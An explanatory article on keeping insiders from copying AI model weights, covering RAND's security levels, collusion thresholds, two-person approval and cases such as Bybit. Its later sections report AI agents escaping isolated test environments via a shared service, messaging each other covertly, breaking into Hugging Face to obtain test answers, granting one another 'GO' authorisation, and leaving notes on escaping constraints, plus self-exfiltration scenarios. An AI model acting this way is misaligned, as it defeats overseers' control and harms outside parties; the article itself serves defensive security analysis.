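# Access controls that keep any one person or small group from copying a whole AI model

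## Model weights and the people who can reach them

Weight security is the part of computer security that tries to stop people from copying a trained AI model without its developer's permission. A model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program that computes with them is small by comparison, and anyone who has all the weights can run the model. Full exfiltration means getting a complete, usable copy outside the developer's control. To help keep any single employee or small group from doing this, developers can require a second person's approval before files move, divide decryption keys or weights among several holders, use hardware that releases weights only to approved code, and cap how much data can leave.

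A thief can steal a model just by copying its weights. The developer's own files stay where they were and work as before, and nobody can call a copy back once it has reached another machine. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a copy is valuable because the weights condense most of what goes into a frontier model (one that matches or beats the best of its time). That includes the training data, the engineering and the computing. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4's computing and nearly $200 million for that of Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would have to pay for all of this again to reproduce the weights. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024, and the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights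 fill. An expert might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a cross-industry task force on protecting weights, pointed out in the talk *Security* that someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. The developer also loses any say over who uses the model and for what.

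Copying a model is quick. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte, which fits on a pocket drive. Over a network link of 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Over a one-gigabit office line, it takes about two and a quarter hours. Storing each weight in two bytes, also a common format, doubles the file size and the transfer times. These times assume that the thief has the whole link and that nobody interferes.

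RAND considers the large size of weights an advantage for the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice and block than a page of notes. By contrast, an engineer can memorize an architecture. RAND also observes that most work with a model does not require free read access to the full weights. To test a model, a researcher has to send it inputs and look at the outputs, and software can read the weights for them. Most of the controls depend on this difference between using a model and having a copy of its weights.

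### Where the copies are

An AI developer keeps many copies of a model's weights, because training, research, internal use and the public service all need them at the same time. Some customers also run a model on their own premises. Different people can reach each copy, including some who never work on the model.

| Where the weights are | Why they are there | Who can typically reach them |
|---|---|---|
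| Training clusters | The chips hold the weights in memory while training changes them | Researchers on the run, infrastructure administrators, data-centre technicians |
| Checkpoints | Training software saves the weights at intervals, so that a crash does not lose the run | Researchers who resume or test the model, storage administrators, the cloud provider's staff if the storage is rented |
| Inference servers | The machines that answer users' requests need the weights loaded, often at several sites | Deployment engineers, administrators, cloud and data-centre staff at each site |
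| Backups | They guard against failed disks and mistakes | Storage and backup administrators |
| Researchers' workspaces | Researchers fine-tune the model, test it or study its internals | The researcher, and anyone who administers or breaks into that machine |
| Customers' premises | The customer runs the model itself | The customer's own staff and contractors |

Checkpoints often hold the training algorithm's working data as well as the weights, which makes them several times larger than the finished model, but a thief can copy the weights alone. Workspaces are probably the hardest to keep track of. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were still sometimes stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centres.

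RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among the ways around a security system. It notes that a thief can take the weights from such a copy even if the rest of the system is sound.

Everyone in the right-hand column is an insider, meaning they have legitimate access to the developer's systems or premises. Even loyal insiders can put the weights at risk. RAND's list of human routes to the weights includes bribery and the planting of job candidates, but also extortion, which works on honest people. An outsider who steals an employee's account can reach whatever that employee could.

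### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick for how well a developer protects its weights, the scale from SL1 to SL5, comes from the same 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It compiled 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which of five classes of attacker could manage each one, and then defined a security level to match each class:

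- SL1 can probably stop amateurs and untargeted attacks.
- SL2 can probably stop most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort.
- SL3 can probably stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, disgruntled employees included.
- SL4 can probably stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, the kind they are able to run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

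RAND's security levels cover insiders only from SL3 up. RAND says the SL2 threat model excludes them, even though they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore meet SL2 in full while a single administrator could still copy the whole model.

Two of RAND's recommendations apply directly to that administrator. At SL2, it tells developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored, access-controlled systems, which it calls a prerequisite for many other controls. An approval rule on one storage system achieves little if five others hold the same files. At SL3, it tells them to reduce the number of people with authorised access. Experts disagreed about how far to go. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls aggressively, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible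 or unjustified. RAND suggests easing this conflict by restricting the interface as well as the headcount. If people can work with the weights only through software that makes copying hard, a larger group can keep working at less risk.

RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the highest levels. At the extremes, some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND judged SL5 unattainable at the time. In August 2026, it published a detailed list of SL3 controls.

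Outsiders can mostly only guess where companies stand on the scale. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some well below. She said this was her own impression and that companies do not publish their levels. If she was right, many leading developers were then only beginning to defend against their own staff.

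### Three insider cases

The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Three cases that culminated in 2026 support this view, although none is known to have involved model weights.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from the company's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded them to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026), describes the material as trade secrets about Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and does not mention model weights. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic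 espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, a federal judge threw out part of the conviction, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* (2026), the judge overturned the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day short of twelve months in prison.

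Ding worked alone, used the access his job gave him, and kept uploading for most of a year. The two thousand pages he took probably come to a few hundred megabytes at most. A terabyte of weights would be thousands of times larger, and so much harder to hide in uploads spread over the same period, provided that somebody is measuring the traffic.

In the second case, the insiders did nothing. In July 2026, researchers at Hacktron, a security startup, found a flaw in how Discourse, the outside software that runs OpenAI's public forum, processed image files. Using Anthropic's AI model Claude, they wrote an attack that got them into the forum's server, where they found users' sign-in tokens (strings of characters that prove a user has logged in). Some belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT. *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026) describes how the researchers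 then used an employee's account on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to reach the company's main internal code repository. The whole attack took less than 72 hours, and the researchers stopped after proposing one harmless change to a file.

Plumb writes that they stopped short of reading source code, but OpenAI's own review found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata and code changes, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report. Nobody has suggested that they took weights. People familiar with the repository told the Journal that it isn't thought to contain them, and OpenAI later said the same in a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026. But five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anybody with access to the code could see the details of many projects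 unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict access controls. If that description is right, the separation kept one stolen account from giving access to the model.

The third case is still an allegation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Federal prosecutors say an OpenAI engineer planted it after using AI chatbots to help build and conceal it. They have charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications, and his attorney denies any foreign subterfuge, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026). Prosecutors also allege in the complaint that he planned to place more devices around the office, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device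 found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI fired him and said, while the FBI was still investigating, that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or exfiltrated weights, source code or customer data.

Access controls on weights do almost nothing to protect training methods, which are much easier than weights to steal with a recorder in a meeting room. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's companion study from July, explain that techniques and design know-how, unlike weights, generally do not exist as one digital object that a company can secure. They are spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some can leak through a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Requiring two people to approve a file transfer, for example, does not stop either of them from revealing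 a method in conversation. The main remedy the researchers propose is compartmentalisation, which means limiting who knows what.

### Thefts of weights on record

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading developer's closed weights (weights that the company keeps to itself) has been publicly confirmed. However, weights that developers had shared with selected outsiders have leaked. By RAND's count in 2024, a model among the best of its day had leaked irreversibly at least once, arguably twice. The press reports RAND cites concern Meta's language model in March 2023, which Meta had given to approved researchers, and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024, which Mistral had given to early customers.

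Anlatan, a smaller company that runs the text and image generator NovelAI, had a closed model leak. It complained to Google in November 2022 that a user was distributing leaked NovelAI checkpoint files, according to a copy of the notice on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In a separate takedown request to GitHub, the code-hosting service, Anlatan said it had twice caught the same user distributing its model and development code.

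It is hard to say how reassuring the leading developers' clean record is. Many of the national security experts RAND spoke to said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Copying a model also leaves the original in place, so a developer without good logs could have its weights stolen and not find out.

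## Counting how many people a theft would need

Since a clean record proves little, a developer can learn more by working out in advance how many people a theft would take. The collusion threshold is the smallest number of people who, acting together, could achieve full exfiltration by any route. To find it, a developer lists every route to a complete copy, counts the people each route requires, and takes the lowest count. If c(r) is the size of the smallest group that can carry out every step of route r, then the threshold T is:

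T = minimum of c(r) over all routes r

If T = 1, at least one insider could take the model alone.

A person counts towards c(r) only if the thieves have to persuade them, threaten them or steal their account. An honest technician whom the thieves can trick into shipping a drive doesn't count, because the thieves don't need to recruit them.

Because T is the minimum across all routes, a new control on one route raises it only if every other route needs more people than T. A lab can spend heavily on guards and cameras without raising T. The calculated T is an upper limit on the true value, because the list of routes may be missing one that needs fewer people.

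RAND's catalogue of 38 attack methods is a reasonable place to start the list. RAND included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that are not public. A developer has to combine that catalogue with an inventory of its own copies of the model.

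### Least privilege and separation of duties

A company can follow either of two older security principles and still have a T of one, meaning that one person could copy the whole model. Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires. Separation of duties means giving different steps of a sensitive task to different people.

Least privilege, which gives each person only the access their job requires, reduces the number of people who can copy the model alone, but it doesn't guarantee that a theft needs more than one person. The storage system's administrator, for example, may need permission to read every file, and in that case can copy the model without anyone's help.

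*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, defines a separation-of-duty policy as one under which no k − 1 users together have all the permissions for a sensitive task, so at least k people must cooperate. If such a policy holds for every route to copying the model, a theft needs at least k people. Companies usually enforce separation of duty indirectly, by assigning staff to roles and forbidding anyone to hold two conflicting ones, such as requester and approver. That ban works only if the permissions are properly divided among the roles. If a single role carries every permission for the task, someone in that role can obey the ban and still do everything alone. A ban that worked at first can also stop working when somebody later adds a permission to a role.

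Li and colleagues give an example of how one person can get round such a policy over time. Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. He then loses that permission and gains permission to authorise payments, so he can authorise payment for his own order without ever holding both permissions at once. Similarly, an engineer working on storage could copy an encrypted backup of the weights, transfer to the team that manages the keys, and decrypt the copy months later. A careful count therefore includes what people could access in earlier jobs, unless the developer has since made the old copies useless.

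Li and colleagues proved that testing the policy directly is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large company. They also showed that one version of the problem, checking whether a given set of role bans enforces the policy, can be translated into a standard logic problem that existing software often solves quickly.

### An invented lab with five routes

Suppose a lab keeps one model and lets 200 people download its weights. It encrypts its backups and disks, and a separate team holds the keys. Its security staff have found five routes to a complete copy. The table gives the number of people needed to steal the model by each route with no approval rule, with two-person approval for downloads, and with two-person approval for both downloads and changes to the rule.

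| Route | What the thieves do | No rule | Downloads need approval | Rule changes need it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved download | A researcher copies the files with the official tool | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup restore | A storage administrator restores a backup and a key administrator decrypts it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inference server | A deployment engineer reads the weights from memory, in a session that a colleague has to join | 2 | 2 | 2 |
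| Approval-system administrator | The person who runs the download system gives their own account free access | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical disk | A technician removes the disks, a guard lets them out and a key administrator decrypts them | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Collusion threshold** | | **1** | **1** | **2** |

The approval rule raises the number of people a download takes from one to two, but a theft still needs only one, because the administrator can exempt their own account, copy the weights and restore the setting. The rule helps because it cuts the number of people who could act alone from 201 to one. A developer should track both how many people a theft needs and how many different people or groups could carry it out.

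Once every change to the rule needs a second administrator, the threshold T rises to two. That requirement has to cover the approval software and the machine it runs on as well as the settings, because anyone who can replace either the software or the machine has the administrator's power. To raise T to three, the lab would have to strengthen every route except the physical disk, so hiring more guards would not raise T.

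The counts are based on each person doing only one of these jobs. If a storage administrator covers for the key team over the holidays, that administrator could steal the model alone by restoring a backup.

### The odds of two bad people

How much a second person helps depends on how rare bad people are, where "bad" covers anyone corrupt, coerced or hacked. Suppose that each of the lab's 200 authorised people has a 0.5% chance of being bad in a given year, and that one person's going bad makes no difference to anyone else's chances. The 0.5% is made up, and the real rate could easily be several times higher or lower. The sums are:

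- Nobody is bad: 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.367
- Exactly one person is bad: 200 × 0.005 × 0.995¹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.369
- At least one is bad: 1 − 0.367 ≈ 63%
- At least two are bad: 1 − 0.367 − 0.369 ≈ 26%

So in about one year in four, the lab has at least two would-be thieves, enough to defeat a two-person rule. But they still have to find each other, and sounding out colleagues is dangerous because a thief doesn't know which of them would report it.

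The lab can make collusion much harder by having software pick each approver at random. A bad requester then has about a 0.5% chance of being assigned a bad approver. The lab has one bad person a year on average (200 × 0.005), so if every bad person tries once, the yearly chance that a bad approver approves a theft is also about 0.5%. If bad people could always find each other and choose their own approvers, that chance would be 26%.

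The protection from choosing approvers at random disappears if the requester can keep drawing new ones. Suppose one of the other 199 people is an accomplice, and the software lets a requester see who the approver is, withdraw the request and file it again. Each draw has a 1/199 chance of picking the accomplice, so after 138 draws the requester is more likely than not to have found them. A script could make that many draws in an afternoon. Keeping the same approver when someone refiles a request would prevent this.

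The results also depend heavily on the number of people and on the rate:

| Authorised people | Yearly chance that each is bad | At least one is bad | At least two are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.1% | 18% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 63% | 26% |
| 200 | 2% | 98% | 91% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut access to the low tens of people. In this example, cutting the access list from 200 people to 20 reduces the chance that it includes at least one bad person by a factor of less than seven, but reduces the chance that it includes at least two by a factor of nearly sixty. A smaller list and a two-person rule therefore reinforce each other.

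### When one cause reaches both people

All of these figures assume that people go bad independently, and there are several ways in which they might not.

Suppose everyone at the lab uses the same type of laptop, and there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker finds a flaw in it and takes over every employee's account. Random assignment doesn't help in such a year, because every possible approver is compromised. The yearly chance of a theft through the approval system rises from about 0.5% to about 1.5%. The shared flaw therefore adds twice as much risk as the separate failings of all 200 people, and shortening the list of approvers barely reduces that added risk.

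In the break-in through OpenAI's forum, one flaw exposed more than one employee's sign-in token. An approval system that accepted a token as proof of identity could have counted one intruder as two employees.

A shared manager can have a similar effect. Suppose the 200 people are divided into 25 teams of eight, each with a manager, and teammates can approve each other's requests. If two members of each team would follow their manager's instructions without asking why, any of the 25 managers could carry out the theft alone. At the same 0.5% rate, the chance that at least one manager is bad is 1 − 0.995²⁵, or about 12% a year. Drawing approvers from outside the requester's chain of command removes most of that risk.

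A state that recruits insiders deliberately breaks the assumption that they go bad independently. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's security levels, plans for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. After recruiting one insider, such an attacker can find out who approves requests and try to recruit them too. The protection then depends on how hard it is to recruit a second person and how likely that person is to report the approach. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, reports that every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known involved insiders, which is some reason to take the danger seriously.

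The draft by Thiergart and colleagues repeats the advice of NIST, the American standards agency, to consider rotating the duty of approval so that collusion is harder. Rotation does more against a hurried thief than a patient one, who can wait for an accomplice's turn. The draft also requires at least one person from the most closely vetted tier of staff to take part in any two-person approval that involves weights. These people are probably harder to corrupt, but a state that learns who they are has a short list of targets. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private companies can vet people only so far and may need help from government.

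Which insiders are counted matters most when a state is recruiting, since some companies leave certain insiders out of their published commitments. Leaving anyone out can make a theft seem to need more people than it does.

### Two accounts, and orders from the top

Administrators often have one account for email and another for maintenance. If approval software checks only that two account names differ, an administrator can approve their own request. The company therefore needs a reliable record of which accounts belong to which person, including accounts meant for programs, which anyone with the password can use. Whoever maintains that record could add a fake employee to approve their own requests, so the list of ways to steal the model should include that job.

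If both approvers report to the chief executive and would obey an order to approve a copy to an outside server, the chief executive can steal the model without a second account. Neither approver counts toward the number of people needed, for the same reason that the tricked technician doesn't, so the theft needs one person. A table of permissions doesn't show whether an approver would refuse an order or what might happen to them for refusing.

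Approvers can't refuse every request from the chief executive, who has legitimate reasons to move weights, for example to a new data centre. A partial remedy is to require one of the approvals to come from someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a person who answers to the board or works for another organisation.

### Counting AI agents

AI agents are models that carry out tasks using software tools, and they can hold accounts and approve requests much as employees do. An engineer who directs fifty agents counts as one person, even if each agent has its own account, because they all follow that engineer's instructions. A safe way to count is to add an agent's permissions to those of everyone who can instruct it. If one agent can request a download and another can approve it, and both take instructions from the same engineer, that engineer can complete the download alone.

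The danger is greater if the agent is itself the model the thief wants. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described how a malicious insider could hijack a well-behaved AI and make it hand its own weights to a foreign government. It also raised the possibility that a capable model could escape its test environment and copy itself to an outside server. If that happened without human help, the number of people needed would be zero.

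Thiergart and colleagues call models that may try to exfiltrate themselves "a distinct form of insider threat". Their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to such models, but they expect defences against states to provide much of the protection needed. If a model counts as an insider, a developer has to decide whether two copies of it count as two insiders. Copies have the same weights, so an argument or planted instruction that persuades one will probably persuade another. Having one copy approve another's request is therefore closer to letting a person approve their own request.

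### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI showed how quickly separate copies can start acting together. The company was testing how well several models could break into software without some of the safeguards its public products have. The agents ran in environments isolated from the internet, and agents on different tasks were not meant to communicate.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's models got round both restrictions. They found that an internal service for installing software, which they could all reach, also let them leave messages for one another and get onto the internet. From there they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for the answers to their test. Other models gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face reported the attack to the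 police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026).

The agents were trying to get test answers, not weights, but the incident is a good test of the independence assumption because the separation between agents depended on a service they shared. Once they could leave messages, agents with different tasks pooled their discoveries and computing power and divided up the work. An agent left the first such message during training on 12 May, and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the activity came on 19 July.

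One exchange between two AI agents closely resembled a two-party approval. The first agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover attacking an outside company. The second posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, though no human had authorised anything.

Some other agents read the message board and declined to take part, and some took steps to stop a transfer of private data. When one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, the reply was a refusal. So copies of a model don't always agree, and an approver copy would probably stop some bad requests. But a requester who can keep asking needs only one approval. If each copy refuses nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is 1 −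 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

Using a different model as the approver may help less than hoped. An internal research model drove most of the break-in, but agents running another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset. Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Other companies, including Anthropic and Meta, have reported similar incidents during cybersecurity tests, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. For now, the cautious choice is to count all copies of a model as one party, and probably all of one developer's models too, and to leave the second approval to a human.

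### OpenAI's August redesign

OpenAI responded by setting a kind of collusion threshold for machines. Immediately after the incident, it paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case which workloads (jobs running on the cluster, such as tests or training runs) could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a new design in which compromising a single workload or supporting service should not be enough to give an attacker access to the internet or OpenAI's other internal networks.

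Every route from a workload to the outside should require compromising at least two components. In the notation used for the invented lab, that means c(r) is at least two, counting compromised components instead of people. In July, the critical step required compromising only one, because the software-installation service had its own internet access and agents that could exploit the service gained that access.

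OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, meaning access that an account keeps even when not using it. Both changes make it less likely that one flaw will defeat two barriers. The strictest requirements apply to work with Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities, and to all cybersecurity workloads. OpenAI is building automated tests in which its own models attack these barriers.

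Two is a low threshold against attackers like the July agents, which chained together several previously unknown flaws. A second barrier would probably have delayed them without stopping them. The delay is useful if someone notices in time. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring, which was not running on the tests in July, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that one of the most serious alerts is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

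The redesign reduces what one hijacked program can do. But if one person can change the network controls alone, that person is in the same position as the approval-system administrator in the invented lab, and the threshold is still one person.

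## Requiring a second person's approval

Two-person approval is the most direct way to make a theft need two people. Software or hardware runs an action only after a second authorised person agrees to it. In *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), Anthropic made an early call for AI labs to adopt it, arguing that "two-party control" should cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access to the critical systems. Someone who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and get in for a limited time. Anthropic noted that large technology companies already worked this way to guard against insiders and the most advanced attackers, and it thought that much smaller labs could too. It was still putting the controls in place itself at the time. In 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to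 weights among its protections for Claude Opus 4.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a researcher at the invented lab wants to study the model's internals and needs the weights on a test machine for an afternoon. In a well-built system, the request would go like this:

1. At the start of the day, the researcher's account can't read the weights, and neither can any colleague's.
2. The researcher files a request that names the model, the test machine, the reason and the time needed.
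3. Software picks an approver at random from outside the researcher's team, and keeps the same approver if the researcher withdraws the request and files it again.
4. The approver reads the request on their own device and signs it with a hardware key, a small gadget that proves who is using it. The signature covers the exact contents of the request, so nobody can reuse it for another model or machine.
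5. The approval software issues a credential, a digital pass that lets that machine read those files for four hours.
6. The storage system checks the pass before it sends the files, which are encrypted. A separate key service checks the pass again before it decrypts them.
7. Both systems record what they did in a log that neither the researcher nor the approver controls.
8. After four hours the pass stops working, and software wipes the copy from the test machine.

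Taking away permanent access removes most of the opportunity for a quick theft. If all 200 researchers could always read the weights, a thief could use any of their accounts to do so at any time. If each researcher instead gets approval for ten four-hour sessions a year, their accounts have access for 8,000 of 1.75 million account-hours, so a thief who breaks into one account at a random moment has about a 0.5% chance of being able to read the weights. But a thief who can hide in the account for weeks can wait for the researcher's next approved session.

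The routes the rule covers depend on which system checks the pass. If only the official download tool checks it, a storage administrator can read the disks directly without approval. If the key service checks it, the rule covers every copy encrypted with that key, including backups and stolen disks, but not copies already in readable form, such as those in the memory of inference servers.

The log has to be tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can change it without leaving a trace. One common method is to store in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, which is a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone edits or deletes an old entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. An administrator with full control of the log could recompute all of them, so the lab also needs to keep recent fingerprints somewhere that administrator can't reach. Tenable's *AU-9(5)* reproduces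 a NIST control that requires two people to approve moving or deleting log records. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* reproduces another, under which the staff who administer access don't also administer the logs.

### Rules in software and rules on paper

A company can also write the approval rule into a handbook and trust people to follow it. This makes honest staff more careful, but a thief can ignore the rule and copy the model without anyone's help. If someone with access can open the files without requesting approval, the company has only this kind of rule.

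Some systems allow the copy and notify the security team. This may catch a thief, but one person can still make the copy, and it may be finished before anyone responds.

Software can unintentionally stop enforcing an approval rule. If the approval service crashes, the storage system must either refuse or allow every request. Engineers who want to keep the lab running will be tempted to allow them all, but then anyone who can crash the service can also get the weights. Refusing every request is safer but can stop work, which is one reason labs want an emergency route.

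### NIST's control and the SL5 draft

The standard wording for two-person approval comes from NIST's catalogue of security controls, which calls it dual authorization and numbers it AC-3(2). The control requires organisations to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions, but lets them choose which ones. A company could therefore meet AC-3(2) by requiring two people to approve deleting a backup while letting one person copy the model alone. The two related controls that NIST lists concern backups and the wiping of storage media, where the main danger is destroying data, not stealing it.

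Under NIST's accompanying notes, two authorised people must approve an action before it runs. An authorised researcher can be one of the two, as in the example above. A lab that wants three people involved can require two approvers besides the requester.

The same notes advise rotating approvers, which can conflict with other NIST guidance. The catalogue's two-person rule for system changes, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, calls for two people who can judge whether a change is correct and who are accountable for it. The more people a lab rotates through the duty, the harder it is to find enough who can tell a normal request from a strange one.

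Thiergart and colleagues built their SL5 draft on NIST's catalogue, so it contains AC-3(2) word for word. They add that companies should apply the control above all to operations on the protected models and their encryption keys. Any approval involving weights has to include a custodian, a closely vetted person in the highest of the draft's five tiers of staff.

Under the draft, companies can enforce the rule in two ways. The first is an approval workflow like the one in the example, in which software blocks the action until it has both approvals. Anyone who can alter the software can remove that block. The second is split knowledge, in which each person holds only part of a cryptographic key. No administrator can remove this requirement by changing a setting, because the key doesn't exist in one place until the holders combine their parts.

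The draft also applies a two-person rule to rooms. It requires two authorised people to be present at all times in Red Zones, the areas where staff may process or store protected information. Only custodians may enter unescorted. A custodian must accompany anyone else throughout, including a supplier's repair technician, and the company must log everything that person does. Since the technician probably doesn't count as authorised, a routine repair may require two custodians.

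Two-person presence guards against thefts that approval software can't detect, such as pulling a disk out of a rack. The draft's entrances have interlocking doors and sensors to stop someone from slipping in behind a colleague, but the lab also has to prevent one person from being left inside alone. Door software could do that by opening the doors only for two badges and raising an alarm when one of a pair leaves. The second person also has to be able to tell a repair from a theft, which isn't easy when the work consists of typing commands.

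### Approvers who wave requests through

An approver who sees many similar requests, nearly all of them legitimate, can easily stop reading them. In the invented lab, random assignment kept the yearly chance of an approved theft at about 0.5%, assuming that honest approvers refuse every bad request. If they instead approve 5% of requests without looking, a thief's request succeeds about 5.5% of the time (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005 ≈ 0.055). The yearly chance of a theft then rises to about 5%, roughly ten times as high, so at these rates careless approvers are a much bigger danger than corrupt ones.

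NIST's demand for skilled and accountable approvers is part of the remedy. Approvers are more likely to read a request if they know their names will stay on the record and understand the work well enough to ask why a researcher needs the whole model. Sending them fewer requests also helps, and work that doesn't need the files doesn't need their approval.

A lab can measure how often approvers grant requests they should refuse by having its security team file fake ones. If approvers granted 5% of such requests, the chance that they would refuse 60 in a row would be 0.95⁶⁰, or under 5%. Refusing all 60 is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 5%. The fakes need to resemble a clever theft, because refusing obvious fakes does not show that approvers would catch a real attempt.

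### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded until then. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only after at least three people had signed. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, attribute the attack to Lazarus, a hacking group sponsored by North Korea, and explain how it got three honest people to sign.

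The attackers took over the computer of a developer at Safe, the company that made the wallet software, and used it to change a script on the web page where customers approve transfers. The altered script worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When a signer went to approve a transfer, the script replaced it with a different instruction, collected the signature, and restored the original details, so the next signer also saw a routine transfer. The signed instruction replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers had written, which let them empty the wallet.

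The Bybit attackers needed control of only one computer at a supplier, and no signer had to be dishonest. The counting rule used for model weights excludes people whom the thieves trick, so Bybit's three-signature rule did not raise the number of people needed for the theft.

The signers had a chance to notice. Each approved the instruction on a hardware wallet, a separate device that holds the signing key, and its screen could have shown something different from the web page. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they signed without checking the full details on that screen. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said he had not checked them.

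Checking might not have saved them. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what such devices display and found that the two versions looked alike to anyone who couldn't read raw transaction data. The main visible clue was a field containing a 1 where a plain transfer would have had a 0. Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of that type the month before, so the 1 might not have looked odd.

Their remedies apply fairly well to model weights. One is an independent display, a device that separately decodes what the approver is about to sign and shows it in plain words. This works only if requests are simple enough to put into words. Bybit's wallet accepted arbitrary instructions, which no device could reliably translate, and Rivas and colleagues think a simpler wallet built only for transfers might have prevented the theft. A lab could likewise allow only a few kinds of request, so that the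 device can always show something like "Let test machine 12 read Model A until 6 p.m."

Another remedy is a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed policies, no matter how many people have signed it. At Bybit, anyone who had the signatures could submit the transaction, and the attackers did so themselves. For model weights, the service could block transfers to any machine not in the lab's inventory. It should be run by a different team from the one that runs the approval page, since otherwise one compromised administrator could alter both the page and the check.

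Signing the exact contents of a request, as in the invented lab, stops anyone from changing the request after the approver signs it. It wouldn't have helped Bybit, because the attackers changed the request before the approvers signed it, so the signatures were valid for the altered version.

### The NSA's two-person rule

Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii for the US National Security Agency (NSA), copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents, by the Pentagon's count. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, then introduced a two-person rule. The general idea, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018), was that nobody could access sensitive information without another employee's approval.

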